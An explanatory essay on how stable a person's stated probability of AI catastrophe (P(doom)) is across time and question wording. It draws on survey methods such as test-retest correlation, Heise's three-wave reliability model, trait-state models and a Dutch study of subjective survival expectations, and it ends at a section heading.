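# How Stable a Person's Estimate of AI Catastrophe Is over Time and across Ways of Asking

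## What a personal catastrophe estimate is, and three meanings of "stable"

A catastrophe estimate is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. People who work on AI mostly call it P(doom), where P stands for probability. Researchers, company heads and journalists give such estimates in surveys, interviews and posts, and the figures span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that the probability is effectively zero.

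The term "p(doom)" started as forum slang. It was probably first used in May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler asked on the discussion site LessWrong why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. Tyler's answer was that people who want to save the world need it to be in danger, and that doom gets attention. So people have suspected that these figures reflect the speaker more than the evidence for about as long as the term has existed.

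P(doom) reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of AI's dangers. By September 2026 it was general news. The researcher Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of risking human extinction in a thread that drew more than 170 million views within days, according to the mathematician Klainerman (2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, responded that there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*).

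### What the question asks

Hubinger's figure has a definite outcome (everyone dies) and a definite horizon (ten years). Many other estimates specify neither, and those that do use different ones. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which brought subject experts together with superforecasters (people with top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), had one question on extinction and another on catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10%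 of humanity (roughly 800 million people). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a far lower threshold of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% probability of causing harm on that scale within five years on current trends. Someone could agree with all 18 judgements and still think extinction very unlikely.

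Time horizons range from those five years to no limit. King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), a post that urges people to drop the term, lists possible meanings that include death within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities), and shortly after the arrival of superintelligence.

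The last two are conditional probabilities, and they cause the most confusion when one person's figures seem to disagree. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI safety institute, gave 50% in October 2026, on the condition that someone creates artificial superintelligence. That looks five times as high as Hubinger's "more than 10%", but one person could hold both views. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and that humanity would then have a 50% chance of surviving. Ignoring other routes to disaster, that person should answer 50% to Irving's question and about 10% to Hubinger's. A journalist who collected the first answer in spring and the second in autumn might mistakenly report that the person had become much less worried.

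Hinton's public figures show how hard it is in practice to tell whether different estimates reflect different beliefs. In an interview that Fortune covered, Hinton gave "sort of 10% to 20%" for AI systems taking over, with no date. Digital Watch Observatory's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a conversation in which Hinton gave 20% for catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. In June 2024, Hinton gave both more than 50% as a personal impression and 10 to 20% after taking other people's opinions into account. These figures could express one unchanging belief or several different ones, and the numbers alone are not enough to determine which.

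The answer format matters too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% bin, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The paper's explanations for the gap include an audience that chose to attend, an added remark about "unimpeded" AI progress, bins in place of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Each of these could contribute to the gap without anyone having changed their mind. Some studies don't collect probabilities. Field had 111 AI experts rate their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale. Such a rating measures an attitude, and an answer like "somewhat agree" can't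 be converted into a percentage.

### Why it matters whether the figure holds still

Most forecasters can be checked against outcomes, which is a better test than asking them the same question again. A weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" on a hundred days can count how many were wet, and superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolved within months or a few years. A catastrophe estimate concerns a single event. If that event is human extinction, nobody will be alive to score the estimate. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, the person who said 1% and the person who said 40% will both have seen the outcome they thought more likely. Most people who gave estimates will have died by then, so the estimates can't be scored in time to correct them.

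Some of the people who give these figures don't claim they are reliable either. According to Scribner, Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess" and offering a gut feeling. If so, it is useful to know whether the same person gives the same figure when asked again.

Asking repeatedly is one of the few ways to check a person's estimate of AI catastrophe. An estimate that changes a lot when nothing has happened can't be a good reading of a settled belief. One that stays the same may reflect sound judgement or just habit, since even bathroom scales with a jammed needle show the same weight every time. A good estimate should still change when the evidence does.

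If a person's estimate stays stable, something lasting lies behind it. That could be what the person knows and which arguments they accept, or it could be their temperament, which for this topic is chiefly the tendency to worry. Psychologists distinguish traits, which are lasting dispositions, from states, which are passing conditions such as today's mood. Someone high in trait anxiety worries more than other people most of the time, whereas state anxiety is what that person feels after reading an alarming article, and it may be gone by the next morning. An estimate that mostly reflects a trait should stay similar from month to month, while one that mostly reflects a state should vary. But accepted arguments also last, so a stable estimate does not by itself point to temperament.

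### Three things that can stay the same

"Stable" can refer to a group's average, to the order of the people in it, or to one person's answer.

Mean-level change is the change in a group's average answer between two occasions. Surveys on AI usually report the median, the middle answer, because a few very high answers pull the mean upward. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their positions relative to one another. It is high if the people who were most worried in January are still the most worried in June. Researchers usually measure it by correlating the same people's answers on two occasions, which gives a test-retest correlation. Change within one person is the difference between that person's first and second answers.

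Five invented people show how much these meanings of "stable" can differ. Each person starts with the same estimate in both cases. In case A, everyone doubles their estimate. In case B, the five people swap estimates, so the group still has the same five numbers.

| | First answer | Second answer, case A | Second answer, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Ben | 2% | 4% | 40% |
| Carla | 5% | 10% | 5% |
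| David | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| Esra | 40% | 80% | 2% |
| Median | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 11.6% | 23.2% | 11.6% |
| Rank correlation with first answers | – | 1.0 | −0.8 |

The rank correlation is 1 when everyone keeps their place, around 0 when the old order doesn't help predict the new one, and −1 when the order flips completely. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a person's first and second rank, Σd² is the sum of the squared differences, and n is the number of people. In case B, Ann moves from first place to fourth, Ben from second to fifth, David from fourth to first and Esra from fifth to second, while Carla stays third. The squared differences add up to 36, so the correlation is 1 − 216/120 = −0.8.

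A headline about case A would accurately report that fear of AI had doubled, but nobody's position relative to the others has changed. A headline about case B would report that opinion was steady, because the median, the mean and the entire spread of answers are identical to the first round, but four of the five people have changed their figure at least fivefold. A steady survey median therefore doesn't show whether individuals' estimates are steady.

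The median and the ranking can also both stay the same while individual answers change. If the five had answered 0.5, 1, 5, 20 and 60% the second time, the median would still be 5% and the order would be unchanged, though everyone except Carla would have changed their answer. Only the third kind of stability, in which no individual's answer changes, guarantees the other two.

### Panels and repeated cross-sections

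A panel study asks the same people again, so it can test all three kinds of stability. A repeated cross-section puts the same question to a new sample each time, so it can show only whether the mean estimate changes.

The best-known figures on AI catastrophe come from a repeated cross-section. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and many of the questions went to random subsets of respondents. On the extinction-or-disempowerment question, the median was 5% among 149 researchers in 2022 and 5% among 1,321 in 2023, while the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. This result fits equally well with hardly anyone changing their estimate and with something like case B, so it doesn't show that researchers have settled on their estimates.

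Changes between surveys are no easier to interpret. In the same survey, respondents divide 100% among possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability on "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Some researchers may have become less worried, or the 2023 invitation, which AI Impacts sent to authors from twice as many conferences, may have reached researchers who were already less worried. A cross-sectional survey can't separate these explanations, although a careful comparison of the samples would narrow it down.

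Panels on AI are rarer because they take more effort. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the eighth wave of one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which polled experts, superforecasters and members of the public in April and May 2026. People drop out of panels, and those who stay may remember their last figure and repeat it, which makes them look steadier than they are. Opinions can also change for good reason while a wave is under way. On 8 May, towards the end of the eighth wave, the evaluation group METR added a new Anthropic model to a benchmark that the questions covered, so late respondents could know something that early ones could not. Separating such real changes from noise takes at least three rounds of answers, along with statistical methods.

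### Why percentages mislead at the low end

Whether a change counts as big depends on how it is measured. If Ann goes from 0.1% to 1% and David goes from 10% to 20%, Ann's estimate rises by 0.9 percentage points and David's by 10. But Ann now thinks the disaster is ten times as likely as before, while David thinks it is only twice as likely.

The usual remedy is to work in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. With logarithms to base 10, an estimate of 0.1% becomes −3.0, 1% becomes −2.0, 10% becomes −0.95, 20% becomes −0.60 and 50% becomes 0. On this scale, Ann's estimate moved by 1.0 and David's by 0.35. Natural logarithms would multiply every number by about 2.3 and change nothing else. The scale is useful for real answers because they can differ by a few percentage points and still differ by a large factor. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster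 put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, a difference of less than three percentage points but a factor of about eight.

The choice of scale can decide whether a group looks stable. Suppose Esra says 40% both times, while the other four reverse their order: Ann goes from 1% to 10%, Ben from 2% to 5%, Carla from 5% to 2%, and David from 10% to 1%. The ordinary correlation between first and second answers, computed on the percentages, is 0.91, which most researchers would call excellent stability. Esra's 40% is so far from the other answers that it almost entirely determines this result. On log-odds the correlation is 0.37, and the rank correlation is 0.

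Log-odds can exaggerate differences between estimates near 0% or 100%, where people speak loosely. Field gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99% and Scribner's as 99.99%. On the log-odds scale, these are about as far apart as 1% and 50%, though both may mean no more than "almost certainly". The investor Marc Andreessen's 2024 answer of 0% has no finite log-odds, so an analyst has to drop it or replace it with some tiny number, and the number chosen can change the result.

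## How repeated answers are separated into lasting differences, real change and noise

Suppose a researcher has asked the same people for their catastrophe estimates several times and has converted the answers to log-odds. After subtracting any shift in the group's average, the researcher can treat each person's answer as a sum of four parts:

answer = T + A + S + e

T is the person's lasting level. A changes slowly as the person learns things or changes their mind. S is the person's state on the day they answer. The last part, e, is measurement error, which includes misreading the question, rounding and typing mistakes.

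Suppose Carla's lasting level is 5%, or −1.28 in base-10 log-odds. A year of reading about AI has raised her estimate to 8%, which adds 0.22. An alarming interview this morning has pushed it to 12%, which adds another 0.20. She then rounds to 10% on the form, which subtracts 0.09. The recorded answer is −0.95, and a researcher cannot recover the four parts from that number alone. The parts differ only in how long they last, so the researcher has to compare answers across different gaps in time.

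| Part | Two answers on the same day | A month apart | Ten years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting level (T) | shared | shared | shared |
| Slow change (A) | shared | mostly shared | mostly lost |
| Passing state (S) | shared | lost | lost |
| Measurement error (e) | not shared | not shared | not shared |

If the four parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the answers. The test-retest correlation is then the share of that variance that the two occasions have in common. If T makes up half the variance, the correlation can't fall below 0.5, however long the researcher waits between occasions.

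### Two rounds of answers, and three

With only two rounds, the researcher has one correlation from which to estimate at least two unknowns. A correlation of 0.6 between January and June could mean that nobody's real view changed and 40% of the variance in each round is noise. It could also mean that the survey recorded everyone's view perfectly and people's views really changed relative to one another. The correlation is r₁₂ = R × s, where R is the reliability (the share of variance that is not noise) and s is the stability of people's true views between the two rounds. Any R and s that multiply to 0.6 fit the data.

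Asking again after ten minutes would leave no time for real change, but people would remember their first answer and repeat it. Waiting longer makes this less likely but leaves more time for real change.

The sociologist David Heise published a way out in 1969. It needs a third round, and it works because noise and change affect the correlations differently. Change accumulates, so there is more of it between rounds 1 and 3 than between rounds 1 and 2. Noise doesn't accumulate, because each correlation involves exactly two noisy answers, whatever the gap between them. The three correlations are therefore:

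- r₁₂ = R × s₁₂
- r₂₃ = R × s₂₃
- r₁₃ = R × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the two correlations between neighbouring rounds and dividing by the correlation between the outer rounds cancels both stabilities and leaves the reliability, R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃. If neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.6 and the outer rounds at 0.5, reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.72, and stability per interval is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. With the neighbouring correlations fixed at 0.6, both estimates depend only on the correlation between the outer rounds, as the table shows.

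| r₁₃ | Reliability | Stability per interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Nobody changed, and the answers are noisy |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.83 | Some noise and some change |
| 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.60 | No noise, and people changed a lot |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.50 | Impossible, so an assumption is wrong or the sample is unlucky |

Real data give similar results. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training* reports correlations for neuroticism, the personality trait closest to a tendency to worry, of 0.72 between the first and third years of study, 0.67 between the third and sixth, and 0.57 between the first and sixth. Heise's formula turns these into a reliability of 0.84 and stabilities of 0.86 and 0.80, although each correlation is based on a slightly different number of students. Correcting for noise raises the correlation over the whole period from 0.57 to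 0.68, so the students changed less than they appear to have from the uncorrected correlation.

### How the three-round formula fails

Heise's formula assumes that reliability is the same in every round, that errors are unrelated across rounds, and that a person's underlying view in the next round depends only on their current one. Each of these assumptions can be false. If reliability varies, the formula still gives the reliability of the middle round. If people remember their previous figure and repeat it, the correlations between neighbouring rounds rise more than the correlation between the first and last, and the formula overstates reliability.

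The third assumption rules out people who drift away from their usual view and then come back. *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) applied Heise's method to 265 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans in 2006, 2008 and 2010. For employment, Hout and Hastings suspected that people who had lost a job in the recession were more likely to be back in work by 2010 if they had worked in 2006. The first round would then help predict the third directly, and the formula would no longer separate noise from change. Five questions had estimated reliabilities near 1.1, which sampling error could explain. A question about confidence in the federal government had an estimate of 10, which happens when first and last answers barely correlate. The presidency passed from George W. Bush to Barack Obama between the second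 and third interviews, so people were probably judging different governments.

Sampling error is a serious problem for small panels, and most panels of AI experts are small. With 100 people, a true correlation of 0.5 can easily be measured as anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.63. If the two correlations between neighbouring waves stay at 0.6, Heise's formula then gives a reliability anywhere from 0.57 to 1.07, although reliability cannot exceed 1. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) shows the same problem in real and simulated data, and adds that even minor violations of the third assumption can bias the result badly.

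A model can fit the data well and still count real change as measurement error. Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976), in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, used the Science Citation Index to count the articles that 240 chemists published in each of four years. A four-round version of Heise's model fitted the counts almost perfectly. It put the stability of true output at 0.95 a year and the reliability of the counts at about 0.64. Neither figure was believable, because chemists have good and bad years, and the index doesn't miscount so badly that errors make up a third of the variation.

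Hargens and colleagues then counted one year's articles again in a separate index, Chemical Abstracts, and proposed a different model. In this model, each chemist has a lasting propensity to publish, and the number of articles in a given year depends on that propensity and on that year's luck. The propensity has a stability of 0.93 and the counts have a reliability of 0.94, but the true number of articles correlates at only 0.64 from one year to the next. The data alone couldn't establish the new model, because a version of the old one in which both indexes make the same mistakes fits exactly as well. Hargens and colleagues rejected that version because the two organisations had no way of sharing errors.

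Catastrophe estimates could work like the chemists' articles. Someone who works out a new figure each time, from a lasting inclination towards worry or calm or a lasting set of arguments, might show a Heise reliability of 0.64 even if the survey recorded every figure accurately. Each figure would capture what the person thought that day but reflect the underlying inclination only moderately well. A second measurement on the same day would help here too, such as asking for odds ("1 in how many?") as well as a percentage, though people may adjust their second answer to match the first.

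### Adding a lasting trait

Heise's model has no lasting level. Everything except noise drifts, so the correlation falls to zero given enough time. The psychologists David Kenny and Alex Zautra developed a model that adds a lasting level. *Longitudinal relations between child emotional difficulties and parent-child closeness*, which applies the model to families, gives its current name as the stable trait, autoregressive trait and state model, or STARTS. "Autoregressive" means that each value is a fraction of the previous value plus something new. *Modeling reciprocal effects in medical research* gives the equations, in which a person's true score is the group average plus a fixed personal amount plus a temporary deviation that partly carries over to the next round. Measurement error is then added to the true score.

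For answers at equal intervals, the model predicts a correlation of T + A × aᵏ between rounds that are k intervals apart, where T and A are shares of variance and a is the fraction that carries over from one round to the next. Suppose T and A are each 0.4, the state and error together make up the remaining 0.2, and a is 0.5. Neighbouring rounds then correlate at 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, and rounds two intervals apart at 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5. These same correlations gave a reliability of 0.72 and a stability of 0.83 under Heise's model. Three rounds therefore can't distinguish the two models, even though they predict different correlations for later rounds.

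| Intervals between answers | Heise's model | Model with a lasting trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Heise's model implies that the original ranking has almost vanished after ten intervals, while the model with a lasting trait implies that a good part of it is permanent. A researcher who wants to know whether something permanent lies behind catastrophe estimates therefore needs at least four rounds, and preferably more, because 0.42 and 0.45 are hard to tell apart in a small sample. Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019) makes the same point about personality data and cites an analysis that pooled many smaller studies to get around the problem. About 70% of the reliable variance in personality turned out to be lasting trait.

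Even with several rounds of data, models of repeated answers can fail to give usable estimates. *Empirical and Conceptual Problems With Longitudinal Trait-State Models* (Cole, Martin and Steiger, 2005) tested STARTS, then called the trait-state-error model, on simulated data. The model often returned improper solutions, such as negative variances, when there were too few people or too few rounds. Similar problems can occur in large samples. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* (Antoun and Cernat, 2026) fitted Heise-type models to five rounds at a time from household panels in seven countries, with 341,506 respondents in all. Of 291 models, 49 either failed to converge or produced negative variances and had to be refitted with another method.

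With one question per round, the model also can't separate a passing state from measurement error, since neither lasts to the next round. Separating them takes several questions on the same occasion, because a mood should affect all the answers and a typing mistake only one. Lance, Christie and Williamson did this in *Do State and Trait Measures Measure States and Traits*, using the standard anxiety questionnaire, which has separate scales for state and trait anxiety. Among 310 people caring for older adults, the state scale picked up more passing variation than the trait scale. But lasting differences dominated both, so even answers about current anxiety mostly reflected how anxious people generally were.

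### Yardsticks from other questions

A retest correlation for catastrophe estimates means little without a benchmark, and ordinary survey questions provide one. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues fitted a straight line to each person's answers over time, for 609 questions about attitudes, beliefs and habits in seven panels from five countries. The height of the line measures lasting differences, its slope measures real change, and the rest is scatter around the line. Lasting differences typically made up 55 to 70% of the variance, real change 3 to 8%, and scatter 22 to 37%. The 3 to 8% covers only steady movement in one direction, because a view that rises and then falls back counts mostly as scatter. The share of real change was largest for questions whose subject itself changes, such as confidence in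 particular leaders. AI is also changing, so catastrophe estimates might well contain more real change than views on religion or gender roles do.

People report facts more consistently than opinions. Hout and Hastings found a median reliability of 0.92 for facts, 0.71 for beliefs and values, and 0.66 for attitudes. Antoun and Cernat found about 0.94 for facts and 0.77 for self-assessments such as satisfaction with life. A reliability of around 0.7 is therefore normal for a single opinion question.

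Personality questionnaires give more stable scores over long gaps, partly because they add up many answers. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 3,217 correlations from 152 studies, adjusted them to a common gap of 6.7 years, and found that people's rank order becomes steadier with age until about 50. *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change* followed one cohort for ten years and found high stability, although some individuals changed a great deal.

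*From body to mind* collects retest figures for the standard trait anxiety questionnaire. They are higher over two weeks than over two months, but they come from different populations, so the difference may not be due to time. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* gives an intraclass correlation of 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 0.90. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure also falls when the whole group's scores shift.

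The best evidence on risk preference, a person's appetite for taking risks, comes from *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues), which pooled 358 measures and 579,114 respondents from 33 panels. It used a model that separates systematic variance from random error. The model estimates how closely repeated answers would agree if no time passed, how much of the systematic part changes, and how quickly. Self-descriptions ("Are you generally a person who is willing to take risks?") and reports of how often people do risky things were similarly reliable. Experimental tasks, in which people choose between gambles, were far less reliable.

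| Measure | Gap | Retest correlation or reliability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, college years | 6.7 years | 0.54 | Roberts and DelVecchio |
| Personality, age 30 | 6.7 years | 0.64 | Roberts and DelVecchio |
| Personality, ages 50 to 70 | 6.7 years | about 0.74 | Roberts and DelVecchio |
| Neuroticism | 10 years | 0.68 | *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change* |
| Trait anxiety, outpatients in Taiwan | 2 weeks | 0.91 | *From body to mind* |
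| Trait anxiety, various adults | 2 months | 0.65 to 0.75 | *From body to mind* |
| Risk preference, self-description | none (model estimate) | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.70) | Bagaïni and colleagues |
| Risk preference, frequency of risky acts | none (model estimate) | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | Bagaïni and colleagues |
| Risk preference, experimental tasks | none (model estimate) | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34) | Bagaïni and colleagues |

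The risk figures in brackets are 95% intervals. The risk figures describe a gap of zero between answers, so the correlations over months or years are lower still. Reliability also varies widely by subject, from 0.91 for reports of smoking to 0.18 for reports of unethical behaviour. Different measures of risk preference hardly agreed with each other, with an average correlation of 0.17, and Bagaïni and colleagues found little sign that poor reliability was the main reason. A measure can therefore give stable results while measuring something other than what it is named for.

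Beliefs about climate change are perhaps the closest comparison, since they also concern a large, slow and politically charged danger. Hilbig (2024), in *Judgments and beliefs about climate change*, built a questionnaire of 16 statements on whether climate change is real, whether humans cause it, how threatening it is and whether anything can be done. Hilbig describes the rank-order stability of the whole scale over one year as high. Single statements measured the general belief less well. In the first of four studies, the average statement had a loading of 0.62, so the general belief accounted for only about 38% of the variance in answers to it. The rest was noise or something peculiar to that statement. A catastrophe estimate is usually the answer to a single question, so it should look less steady than a 16-item scale even if the underlying beliefs are equally firm.

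### The quarrel over unstable answers

Political scientists have argued for decades about what the remaining noise consists of. In 1964, Philip Converse noted that many Americans gave different answers to the same political question in successive interviews. He argued that large parts of the electorate "simply do not have meaningful beliefs" on the issues (quoted in Zaller and Feldman, 1992) and pick an option almost at random to be polite to the interviewer. He called their answers non-attitudes.

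Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that most citizens do have settled views and that survey questions measure them badly. The two explanations are hard to tell apart using correlations. Suppose 60% of people have fixed views and 40% answer at random. If both groups' answers have the same average and spread, the correlation between two rounds of answers is 0.6, however far apart the rounds are. The correlation is also 0.6 over any gap if everyone has a fixed view and the question has a reliability of 0.6. Heise's formula gives a stability of 1 in both cases, even though 40% of people in the first case have no view.

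Individual answers offer a better test of Converse's and Achen's accounts. Under Converse's, some people's answers hardly change while others' vary widely, and under Achen's, everyone's change a little. Converse's account also implies that well-informed people should answer more consistently, whereas a badly worded question should make everyone's answers less consistent. Some studies found little difference in consistency between politically informed and uninformed respondents, and others found differences, though often modest ones.

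Zaller and Feldman proposed an explanation in between, that people hold many conflicting considerations about an issue and answer according to the ones that come to mind at that moment. Someone who has read about both AI-designed pathogens and AI-designed medicines could give quite different estimates of AI catastrophe on different days without having changed their mind about either.

*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) argues that both Converse and Achen missed the main cause. Jenke and King asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with a few other questions in between. That left no time for real change, and tests suggested that people didn't notice the repetition. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% gave a different answer the second time, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. If everyone were equally consistent, a rate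 of 23% would mean that people chose their preferred option about 87% of the time, since 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 is about 0.23.

Four experiments compared old question wordings from a major American election survey with improved ones, and the rate of inconsistent answers did not change significantly in any of them. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning randomness in the person rather than a flaw in the question. To test this, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better than Candidate B and asked them to vote in four separate contests. Anyone maximising the chance of a good outcome should choose A every time, but 45% didn't. Across eight such experiments, the share who chose in this random-looking way ranged from 45 to 66%.

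The experiments are strong evidence that people are inconsistent even when they have just heard the relevant probability, but they are less conclusive about why. Some respondents may have thought it fair or prudent to spread their votes. Most of the repeated questions were forced choices between two options, often invented candidates. A percentage can shift slightly, while a forced choice can only flip or stay the same, so the 23% can't be used to estimate how often someone would change a catastrophe estimate. It does show that occasion noise, the variation in a person's answers when nothing relevant has changed, can be substantial on questions people have real opinions about.

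How a researcher should deal with the noise depends on its cause. If Converse is right, the researcher should identify the people who have no view and analyse them separately. If Achen is right, the researcher should improve the wording of the questions. If Jenke and King are right, the most useful step is to ask each person several times and average the answers. The average of k answers has a reliability of kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), where R is the reliability of a single answer, provided that the errors are independent and the person's view does not change between answers. Averaging three answers with a reliability of 0.72 each would give a reliability of 0.89.

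## How answers vary with the moment and with the question

To measure how much a stated probability varies, researchers need people to put a number on the same event twice within a few weeks. Jenke and King's forced choices can't show this variation, and nobody appears to have published such a test for AI catastrophe. The closest is a Dutch study of whether people think they will live to a given age, which they also can't look up.

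### Two surveys in one month

De Bresser (2019), in *Measuring Subjective Survival Expectations*, compared the answers that members of one Dutch household panel gave to two surveys, both run in 2011 and 2012. Each year, most people took both surveys in June, and the median gap between them was one week. The Pension Barometer asked people to type their chance of reaching each of several ages, from 0 to 100%. The DNB Household Survey asked nearly the same question but offered a row of numbers from 0 ("no chance at all") to 10 ("absolutely certain"). Four target ages appeared in both surveys, which gave 4,062 pairs of answers.

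| Target age | Pairs | Rank correlation, men | Rank correlation, women | Identical answers | Consistent, strict rounding rule | Consistent, middle rule | Consistent, loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1,513 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 22% | 37% | 46% | 77% |
| 80 | 1,796 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 22% | 31% | 40% | 75% |
| 85 | 462 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 18% | 26% | 34% | 68% |
| 90 | 291 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 16% | 24% | 32% | 61% |

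The correlations range from 0.53 to 0.68, about the same as for questions on how happy people are and somewhat below the reliability of 0.7 typical for a single opinion question. Only about a fifth of the answers were identical.

Most of the disagreement is probably measurement error. Some could be real change, since a month is long enough for someone to receive a bad diagnosis, but De Bresser found little sign of that. Answers agreed no better among people who rated their health the same both times, or among people who took the surveys close together, and the time between surveys didn't predict the size of the difference.

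The study measures occasion noise and format effects together, because the two surveys differed in more than their date. One used percentages and the other a scale from 0 to 10, so someone who answered 65% in the first could not repeat that answer in the second. The Household Survey also asked 14 health questions before the survival questions, while the Pension Barometer asked only one. At the higher target ages, even the average answers differed. Men in their seventies gave themselves a 26% chance of reaching 90 on the percentage scale and a 39% chance on the 0–10 scale. A retest with one fixed format would presumably have shown somewhat better agreement.

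People's expectations looked much more stable when a model treated all of each person's answers as readings of one underlying survival curve. The lasting personal part of that curve correlated at 0.87 between the surveys and made up around 90% of the variation that age, health, income and other background facts left unexplained. So some people in the Dutch panel were consistently hopeful or gloomy about their own lifespan, but any one of their answers was a poor guide to which they were. We can't tell from this correlation whether the steady part came from temperament or from knowledge, such as the age at which their parents died. A researcher with one catastrophe estimate from each person is in the same position as one with a single survival answer from each member of the Dutch panel.

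### Rounding, and what it does near 1%

People round their answers, so someone whose belief lies anywhere between 5% and 15% may say 10%, and two different answers can come from the same belief. De Bresser checked how much of the disagreement rounding could explain under the three rules in the table.

The strict rule treats every answer as being as precise as the form allows, so a 7 on the 0–10 scale matches anything from 65% to 75% on the percentage scale. The middle rule infers each person's rounding habit from all their answers. Someone who typed 100, 60 and 55 evidently rounds to fives, so their 60 stands for 57.5 to 62.5. The loose rule treats every answer as rounded as coarsely as possible. A 50 then always means 25 to 75, and a 100 can mean anything from 50 up, so it is compatible with a 55 in the other survey.

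The loose rule is very generous, so its 61 to 77% is best read as a ceiling on what rounding can explain. The other 23 to 39% of pairs can't come from one belief, even under that rule. *Test-Retest Reliability of Subjective Survival Expectations* (De Bresser, 2016), an earlier version of the work, found that allowing 5 percentage points either way on both answers reconciles a little over 40% of the pairs, and allowing 10 points reconciles 70 to 80%. At the two younger target ages, people with a university degree were also 5 to 8 points more consistent than people who had left school early, a modest gap in the direction that Converse's account of non-attitudes predicts.

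A difference of ten percentage points either way matters little for a survival chance of 60%, but it is about ten times as large as a catastrophe estimate near 1%. The table shows which beliefs a rounded figure can represent.

| Answer | Rounded to the nearest | Belief behind it | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25 to 75% | 3 |
| 50% | 10 | 45 to 55% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 to 15% | 3 |
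| 10% | 5 | 7.5 to 12.5% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 5 | 2.5 to 7.5% | 3 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5% | 3 |
| 0% | 5 | below 2.5% | no limit |
| 0% | 1 | below 0.5% | no limit |

A person who believes 1% and rounds to fives or tens should answer 0%. Many people will avoid that answer because 0% means "impossible", and will instead give the smallest figure that feels like a proper percentage, which may be 1% or 5%. A form that accepts only whole numbers forces everyone to round. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, whose estimate was 0.38%, would have to enter either 0% or 1%, which is almost three times that estimate.

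Rounding can make a small change in belief look large. If Ben rounds to the nearest 5% and his belief drifts from 2.4% to 2.6%, his answer jumps from 0% to 5%. Rounding can also hide change. If David rounds to the nearest 10% and his belief doubles from 6% to 12%, he says 10% both times. Among people who give low figures, a retest correlation therefore partly measures how they round.

### Two guesses from one person

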